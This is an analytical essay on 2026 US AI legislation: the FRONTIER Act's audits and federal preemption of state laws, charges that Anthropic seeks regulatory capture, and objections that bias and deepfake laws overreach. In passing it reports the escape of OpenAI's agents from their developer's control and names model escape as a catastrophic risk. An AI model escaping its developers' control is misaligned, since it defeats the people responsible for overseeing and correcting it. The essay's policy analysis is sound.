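Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety part of the draft as a separate bill and introduced it on 23 July. The bill requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report serious safety incidents and publish information about each model's capabilities and risks. Larger companies must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

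The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work on a model, or the model's use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hassett's idea would have covered this power differently. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

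However, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except under these rules. Companies would gain some protection from the kind of informal pressure Anthropic faced in June, and Congress would take back some control from a White House that kept changing its position.

Later preemption proposals covered fewer subjects but would have lasted longer. Section 9 of the July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and reports of safety incidents. States could still regulate people and businesses that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. But the section has no expiry date. When Doug Fiefia of Utah complained on 1 December about a three-year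 freeze, he was describing the June draft.

The wording raises two problems for states. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. The clause also protects every developer of an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations. A state therefore couldn't make a smaller developer disclose catastrophic risks, and federal law wouldn't do so either.

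The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to preemption in June, now backed the bill, according to Rep. Trahan's office. ARI was more guarded in its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The June draft had included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, pointed out that the July bill doesn't mention them.

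Sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the FRONTIER Act. Houchin mentioned the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had become public that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass during this Congress, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. Obernolte and Trahan both promised companies clear national rules.

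### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption say that companies can't sensibly comply with fifty sets of rules. At the panel where Fiefia spoke, Matt Schruers, who runs the trade association CCIA, said that states may define an AI product differently, and that some laws require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it would need to do so. He also warned, Keith reported, that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too hard. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that a patchwork favours "deep-pocketed" companies, which can afford the lawyers (full exchange in Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

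CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

Defenders of state laws reply that states have acted while Congress hasn't. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide federal lawmakers. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said state legislators had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. Hendrix's account of the June draft supports them, since analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought its frontier provisions drew on laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ted Lieu uses the state laws as leverage. He told Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) that he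 asks the industry whether it wants regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress.

Alan Butler of EPIC offered a compromise at the same panel. He thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections and that courts could then settle any direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different laws. Federal drafters could borrow from three states at once, so those states' frontier laws probably don't conflict much, and a frontier developer can afford to comply with all three. State laws do conflict on age checks, Schruers's best example, but the FRONTIER Act expressly leaves age verification to the states. The Act would therefore make laws that are already similar uniform without resolving the conflict he described.

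### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that changes the bill from a maximum standard to a minimum one, so it would override only state laws that are less protective. She also plans to expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and Trahan may go ahead without him.

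If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law gives developers ten days to report an incident and lets the government fine them $1 million a day, while a state gives them three days but caps fines at $100,000. The state's deadline is stricter but its penalty is weaker, so courts comparing the laws as a whole could find either one more protective. If courts compare them clause by clause, developers could face both the state's deadline and the federal fine. They would then have to follow the strictest rule on each point, which is close to the patchwork they wanted to escape.

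The industry has little reason to accept federal rules if they are only a floor that states can exceed. Democrats from California or New York who vote for a ceiling would be voting to cancel a law their state has already passed. Obernolte and Trahan agreed to federal duties in exchange for uniform rules when Republicans ran the House and Trahan needed Republican votes. She now needs those votes mainly in the Senate.

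Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, so they could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they will have 56 seats and need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted in favour. Trahan's best chance of passing a law is therefore still a version that Obernolte can support. But a bill that passed the House and failed in the Senate would give Democrats a popular bill to campaign on in 2028, and it would leave SB 53 in force.

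## The charge that safety rules protect large AI companies

Michael Kratsios's complaint that a patchwork of state laws favours "deep-pocketed" companies is part of a larger argument about who gains from AI regulation. Anthropic faces accusations of two kinds of regulatory capture. David Sacks, the former White House AI official, says it promotes safety rules that would shut out its competitors, while some safety advocates say it promotes rules too weak to restrain it.

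### How a rule can help the companies it burdens

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly works for their benefit. A government can help an industry in ways its members can't, such as by keeping out new competitors or hampering substitutes. He found, for example, that the weight limits American states set for trucks in the 1930s varied partly with how much the railways stood to lose from trucking.

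Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added moral campaigners to the account in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In his example, Baptists support laws that close liquor shops on Sundays because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers gain from the same laws because their legal competitors have to shut. The two groups don't have to meet, and the Baptists can be sincere. A politician can defend the law on moral grounds and still have the bootleggers' support.

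Safety rules can protect large AI companies because some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI law requires an audit costing $5 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in sales spends 0.05% of them on it. A startup with $20 million in sales and $3 million in profit can't pay, so it closes. If its customers move to the large developer, which makes a 30% profit on sales, the large developer gains $6 million in profit, $1 million more than it spends on the audit.

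If the law exempts companies with sales below $500 million, the startup survives, and the large developer pays $5 million and gets nothing for it. A size exemption can therefore give large companies a reason to oppose a rule they would otherwise have reason to support.

Capture can also happen without anyone shutting out a competitor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who know little about a technology ask the dominant companies for help, although those companies have a stake in the answer. It cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. That definition covers nearly all successful lobbying, including lobbying by unions and songwriters. An accusation of capture is more informative if it means that a rule serves the companies it governs at the public's expense.

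### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks was questioning Anthropic's motives by May 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said on the All-In podcast that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that the company was exaggerating them and had an agenda. On 14 October he replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes the reply, in which Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

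Anthropic had recently backed California's SB 53. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had supported the state law only because Congress was slow, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

In June 2026 Anthropic's Amodei went further, calling for outside testers to check the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft, The Decoder reported. In August Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval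 while China went ahead.

The following month, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said some coordination would need government support because it was legally difficult.

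Sacks, by then chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. He wrote on 13 September that the two had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission. He told them to stop pretending they needed an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or evaluators to police companies that weren't at the frontier. If they made regulation a condition of slowing down, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", according to Townhall (2026).

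This argument is better than the one about fear-mongering, and other writers have developed it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits with product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its products cause. Audits are a fixed cost, while liability grows with a company's reach, so a law that replaced lawsuits with audits would favour the largest companies. The column estimates that Meta's open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and predicts that the gap will close unless the federal government prevents it.

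The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* focuses on how companies that slowed down together could spend less on training without fearing that a rival would overtake them. It compares the idea to a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. The plan would have used trade associations to keep prices high, and applied only to companies with at least 50 employees. If the comparison is fair, exempting small firms doesn't rule out a cartel among large ones.

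Some critics on the left share part of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A rule that keeps every company in its current place benefits the leader most.

### Anthropic's ties to METR

In his September essay, Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

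Anthropic doesn't appear to fund METR. In its account of its finances, METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from frontier companies' employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR took no payment from frontier laboratories for running evaluations. The companies do give METR access to their models and significant free use, which are valuable and which a company could withdraw if it disliked METR's findings.

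The claim about investors is partly right. METR lists Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz took part in that round but didn't lead it, contrary to Townhall's column. The American Conservative says that Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. METR's list of supporters is incomplete and doesn't name Open Philanthropy, which gave about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic gives him a reason to want lenient evaluators, but the speed limits he favours would cost Anthropic money.

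The closest personal tie is through Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. An older METR web page, *Holden Karnofsky*, described him as an unpaid adviser and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities, according to Fortune (2025). METR had developed an early version of the idea behind such policies.

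These connections justify Sacks's word "intertwined", but not the stronger claim in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that regulation would rely on institutions that Anthropic, its investors, its founders and their movement directly control. METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. The overlap is still a good reason for Congress not to choose evaluators on a developer's recommendation.

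Direct payment from an AI company to its evaluator would be a more serious problem than shared donors. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is correct, Accenture has far more to lose by displeasing Anthropic than METR does.

### Exemptions, delays and other companies' opposition

Amodei's main reply is that his proposals exempt small companies. In August he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic has also widened the exemption. Its 2025 transparency proposal suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, according to PPC Land, and its June 2026 framework raised the figure to $500 million.

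The exemptions mostly answer the complaint about fixed costs, but they don't address rivalry among the large companies. Anthropic says it publishes its own safety policy and has advocated laws "that require similar transparency". Such a law would add little expense for a company that already does the paperwork, while a large rival that doesn't would have to start from scratch. That doesn't make the law bad, because the public may well want every frontier developer to meet the standard of the most careful one.

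Other companies' behaviour also does not fit well with the idea that safety rules protect incumbents. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it passed, and OpenAI said afterwards only that it could "live with it". OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Meta put $65 million into its AI election spending and later took back $25 million. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, although it opposes a central AI regulator for other reasons. It predicts that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would also try to capture such a regulator.

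The audit example explains this opposition. Once a law exempts startups, large companies bear its costs without taking customers from the startups, so self-interest would lead them to resist it. Anthropic's support then needs some other explanation. It might expect to gain on its large rivals or attract customers who want a careful supplier, or it might believe its own warnings. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". That may be true, but it doesn't settle the matter. In Yandle's account, sincere people routinely support laws from which someone else profits, and Anthropic could be both the sincere Baptist and the bootlegger who profits.

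Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks demanded. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

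Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Share prices can move for many reasons on any one day, but the rise makes it harder to present the delay as a sacrifice.

In the same announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and general pacing of the frontier. On liability, he wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress followed that advice, a large company that underwent audits could still be held liable.

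Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, still objected that rules written for companies with large legal teams let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club". He also said that Amodei had a plan to control AI but none to control the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the opposite charge

Six weeks before that essay, Politico had reported that Anthropic was quietly showing congressional offices a draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's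 control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same threshold for harm as Anthropic's draft, but lets the commerce secretary issue an emergency order directly. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not block a model over fraud or smaller disasters.

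People who usually agree with Anthropic about the dangers of AI were angrier than Sacks. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft bill might make it harder for courts to stop a dangerous model, because it seemed to take that power from state courts and set a very high bar for federal ones. Bores asked how Anthropic could offer its June ideas unchanged after the Hugging Face break-in. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded the company was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it.

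That fear had some basis, because the Trump administration had made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said someone could take safety seriously and still limit powers that a hostile president might abuse. But a company that asks for officials to have the power to block models, then drafts that power so narrowly that they could rarely use it, has protected itself whatever its reasons.

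Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds came from California law and that some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill without preemption. He promised narrower wording on state laws and acknowledged that the thresholds probably needed another look, according to the reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that a federal bill should mainly set a floor.

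Researchers had described this kind of influence before the draft appeared. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation, none at all, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers through funding and access. The interviews record the experts' opinions and can't show how often any channel changed a law.

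Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' safety work, such as evaluations, benchmarks and open model releases, can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Privacy techniques, such as training on synthetic data, can also help a company claim that existing rules don't apply to it. Mowshowitz gives an example that fits their argument. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its own decisions. A regulator who reads only the first may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

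Sacks fears that outside evaluators will burden companies that aren't at the frontier, while Yew and Judge's argument suggests that these evaluators could help frontier companies avoid a real regulator. Both could be right, depending on how the law is written.

### Testing one clause

Motives are hard to prove, but anyone can check which companies a clause covers, who pays for it, and who asked for it. The outside evaluation requirement in Anthropic's draft is a good clause to check because critics on both sides attack it.

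According to Anthropic (2026), the framework behind the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's warning on 17 October that the bill's compute threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the bill keeps the framework's financial conditions, as Anthropic's description of the bill implies, a startup could cross the compute threshold and still have no obligations until its AI revenue or research spending passed one of those limits.

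His case is stronger for mid-sized companies. By August Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, about 130 times the $500 million threshold. The hypothetical $5 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 1% of its revenue, and Anthropic less than 0.01%. The FRONTIER Act requires an assessment by a licensed outside organisation only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, so Anthropic's clause would apply to much smaller competitors than the House bill's most demanding requirement does.

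Developers would pay their own evaluators, but the fee couldn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but Bullock noted that the government would not license them. He expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Cimino said Anthropic was still working out how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

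Anthropic wrote the clause, and OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside audits in Illinois. Sacks, who speaks for startups, opposes the bill that contains the clause. Capture theory predicts this pattern. But safety advocates also want outside evaluation, and they dislike how little the draft would demand of that evaluation. The coverage rule gives Anthropic at most a small advantage over mid-sized rivals. The payment rule would help every covered company by letting each hire its own inspector.

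## Objections that AI laws go too far

An AI law can go too far even if no company gains from it. Critics use "overreach" for several complaints that lawmakers would have to answer differently. A legislature can fix a vague definition by rewording it, but that won't satisfy someone who opposes any duty that applies before a harm occurs.

Many of these objections concern algorithmic discrimination laws, which require companies to guard against automated decision systems treating protected groups unfairly. Colorado passed the first broad one in 2024. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, listed ten more states where similar bills were under consideration or expected.

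### Filtering résumés with a chatbot

The bills Ball describes apply when AI is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as one about a person's job, loan or schooling. A business that uses AI this way has to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for each use. Ball says ChatGPT would "maybe" count as a substantial factor if he used it to filter résumés and then chose whom to hire himself.

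Colorado's 2024 law defined a substantial factor as something AI generates that "assists in making a consequential decision" and is "capable of altering the outcome". If a chatbot picks 20 of 200 job applicants, and the owner reads only those 20 applications before hiring one person, the shortlist would almost certainly have met that definition. Hiring is plainly a consequential decision, and the 180 people whose applications the owner never read had no chance of the job.

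Virginia's bill, HB 2094, was less clear because it exempted systems intended to "perform a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision". An employer could argue that sorting job applications only prepares for the assessment, but an applicant rejected at that stage could reply that the sorting was the only assessment she got.

In Ball's other, harder example, an employer advertises a job on social media, and the platform's algorithm shows the advertisement mostly to young people. The employer didn't choose the audience and may not know who saw the advertisement, but might still have to write an impact assessment. The EU's AI Act is clearer on this point but no narrower, because it names both targeted job advertisements and software that filters applications as high-risk uses.

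One argument for broad wording is that companies can avoid narrow laws. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software applies only where the software effectively makes the decision, and advocates complain that employers can escape it by having someone glance at the results. But broad wording can cover software that lawmakers didn't have in mind. California's State Water Board warned that its Excel workbooks could fall under AB 1018, a state bill on automated decisions, according to Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025).

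### Paperwork before any harm

Virginia's bill would have required a business's impact assessment to disclose "any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination" and the steps the business had taken to reduce it, even if the business had never treated anyone unfairly.

In a 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball compared these documents to the environmental impact assessments that the United States has required for many construction projects since the 1970s. He thinks the environmental assessments put the burden of proof on builders and have made it harder to build things. He also noted that a failed Connecticut bill could have treated plumbing and electrical work as essential services. A plumber who used a chatbot to answer enquiries and write quotes might then have needed a separate assessment for each task.

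Chilson and his co-authors (2022) made a similar argument in *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations*. They added that developers now release new versions of their software weekly or even daily, so requiring prior certification would slow improvements "to the speed of government".

Defenders of advance assessments argue that governments often require checks beforehand when victims can't easily detect or undo a harm. Diners can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen, and a rejected applicant rarely learns that software screened her out. The case for an advance assessment is therefore much stronger in hiring and lending than in plumbing, where customers know when a plumber refuses to come.

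Ball also argues that anyone who assesses an algorithm for bias should compare it with the people who would otherwise decide, since a flawed algorithm may still be fairer than they are. That seems right, but it supports better assessments as much as it supports having none, because nobody can make the comparison without some measurement of the algorithm's results.

### Does compliance add 5% to 17%?

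Ball used the estimated cost of the EU's AI Act as a rough guide to what the American state bills would cost. He wrote that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had estimated that the Act could add as much as 17% to a company's spending on AI, but would more normally add 5% to 15%.

The 17% figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), whose *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* was prepared by CEPS and two consultancies for the European Commission. They added up the staff time and purchases a company would need each year to meet the planned requirements for a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

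| Requirement | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of €170,000, but only for a company that does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing good practice and growing experience to cut the cost to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025. They also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk and face these costs. On those assumptions, they projected that companies in the EU would spend between €347 million and €726 million on compliance in 2025, about 1.1% of the €32 billion to €66 billion they expected to be invested in AI there that year.

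The conclusion of a study on the cost of the EU's AI Act, co-written by the think tank CEPS, was easy to misread because it put the cost at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost" without repeating that this applied only to regulated systems. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, applied the 17% to all AI spending in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) and concluded that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this "grossly exaggerates" the cost.

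The same reply suggests that Ball's lower range came from the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Ball seems to have read this share of systems as a share of spending.

The true cost could still be well above 1.1%. Renda and colleagues left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, which ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour for legal experts. They valued staff time at €32 an hour, which industry representatives thought too low. They also left out outside certification, which they estimated would add another 10% to 14% of the cost of developing a system that needs it.

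The 17% figure is a poor guide to the cost of American state bills for other reasons. Tests of robustness and accuracy make up more than a third of it, while the state bills mainly require plans, assessments and notices. On the other hand, the calculation assumes a custom-built system. Ball points out that CEPS did its work before ChatGPT, and that general-purpose chatbots could raise the cost. For a shop that pays $240 a year for a chatbot, 17% is only $41, less than most lawyers charge for an hour. One day's work on an impact assessment would probably cost the shop more than the chatbot.

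California's official estimates for its own privacy rules are a closer comparison. According to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (2025), state economists expected a risk assessment to take a business 120 hours in the first year and cost about $6,800. Rules on automated decisions would take another 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time, or $21,900 to $32,800. Later years would cost 15% to 30% as much. Rinehart thinks these figures are too low, partly because small firms would have to hire consultants. At the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants, the risk assessment alone would cost $17,760. He also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the costs. Most of their estimates were higher than the state's, but they are weak evidence of what companies will pay.

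All these estimates are based on the cost of human labour, but AI may soon do much of the work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that future AI systems will be able to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. That would weaken the objection to cost, but it would also make it easier for a business to file an assessment that none of its staff had read.

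### Developers who don't control how people use their models

Frazier criticises state bills such as Washington's HB 2157 in *Blocking AI’s Information Explosion Hurts Everyone* (2026), which the Cato Institute carried on its website. The bill would require AI developers to use "reasonable care to protect consumers" from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but doesn't define reasonable care. A developer could face a claim because an employer used its general-purpose model to screen job applicants. Frazier expects startups to respond by avoiding useful products, such as tools that match unemployed people with vacancies.

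Defenders can answer that courts have applied reasonable care in negligence cases for generations without a statutory definition. The duty requires a developer to take sensible precautions against foreseeable misuse, but doesn't make it responsible for everything a customer does. Developers also know things their customers can't find out, such as what data a model was trained on.

Ball has objected in two posts to laws that make companies responsible for bias in AI models. In 2024 he complained that most laws put the burden on the business using a model, although few businesses are equipped to judge how a language model might be biased. In 2025 he objected that the new bills also made developers liable for negligence. These objections are consistent because he thinks existing discrimination law is enough. But if it isn't, someone has to carry this duty, or rejected applicants will bear the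 harm.

The problem is worse for open-weight models, because developers can't recall or monitor copies that other people have downloaded. California's SB 1047 required developers of the most expensive models to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which nobody could do for a model running on thousands of strangers' computers. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, amended it so that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but open-weight developers still worried about liability for what others did with modified versions. Supporters of such duties think a developer should be more careful before releasing a model it can't take back.

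### Existing law and its delays

HB 2157 defines algorithmic discrimination as using AI in a way that causes "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The word "unlawful" supports the critics' case because it suggests that the bill targets conduct another law already forbids. Frazier and Chilson argue that government should enforce existing laws against discrimination, whether an employer used AI or a spreadsheet. Ball agrees that the bills forbid little that is new, but he thinks they are novel in trying to stop discrimination before it happens.

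Civil-rights groups want some of the requirements that critics say go too far. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law supported the AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 Senate bill by Ed Markey that would require independent audits of software that makes decisions about people, before and after a company puts it into use. People who don't know that software rejected them can't sue over it, and those who do know still have to prove discrimination by a system they can't inspect.

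One lawsuit gives some support both to the objection that existing law already covers AI and to the reply that it works too slowly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used hiring software from the company Workday. He sued Workday in 2023, and in 2024 a federal judge allowed much of the case to go ahead, so existing law could reach a software developer. But the judge did not let other applicants over 40 join his age discrimination claim until May 2025, and she had still not decided whether the software discriminated.

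Ball doubts that the problem is large enough to justify new laws. He cites a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition, among thousands of arrests, with all charges eventually dropped. But those are only the cases that reporters could identify, and the people were still arrested. Ball also describes software that recommended less care for Black patients because hospitals had historically spent less on them. He calls it badly designed but doubts that it justifies importing the AI Act. The patients would have had difficulty noticing the flaw, and even more difficulty suing over it.

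Delaying the use of AI can also hurt people. Frazier cites a National Fair Housing Alliance study that found AI may reduce the disparities that human bias causes in mortgage lending. A rule that discourages lenders from using such a tool leaves lending decisions to biased people.

The argument that existing law is enough also depends on who enforces that law. Under the theory of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. Software bias often works this way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. A year later the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, arguing that it was unconstitutional to make AI companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. People can still bring their own cases, but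 the administration, which opposes new state laws, has also cut back its enforcement of part of existing law.

### Speech and the courts

Critics who say AI laws go too far have won most clearly on speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, American courts generally require the government to show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means. So when critics claim that existing law already covers a harm, the government has to disprove it.

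In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, a California law passed that year against deceptive AI content about elections. The judge struck it down in August 2025. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park ruled against Hawaii's anti-deepfake law in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. She found that the state had not shown that its existing laws were insufficient, according to The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law*. She also objected that the law exempted broadcasters and that its mandatory disclaimer would change the message of a joke. Political scientist Danny de Gracia, who defended the law, had argued that a label would not seriously inconvenience a satirist and that voters need protection from realistic fakes.

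A few words in Montana's deepfake law, SB 25, were enough to defeat it. According to PJ Media's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026), the law defined a deepfake as synthetic content about a candidate or party made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of its subject or otherwise deceive a voter. It required a prominent disclosure on such content in the 60 days before voting. A conservative political committee had sent mailers with altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags. A state official dismissed complaints about the mailers under the law's exception for satire, but the committee sued because it feared further investigations.

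In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law probably discriminated by viewpoint, because it treated damaging fakes differently from equally false but flattering ones. The attorney general's office replied that Montanans "deserve to know when they're being deceived", according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). Watters's order protects only the committee and its leader, so the state can still enforce the law against others. Montana could meet her main objection by requiring the same label on flattering fakes, but Park's ruling on disclaimers suggests that another judge might reject that too. More than 30 states have laws on political deepfakes.

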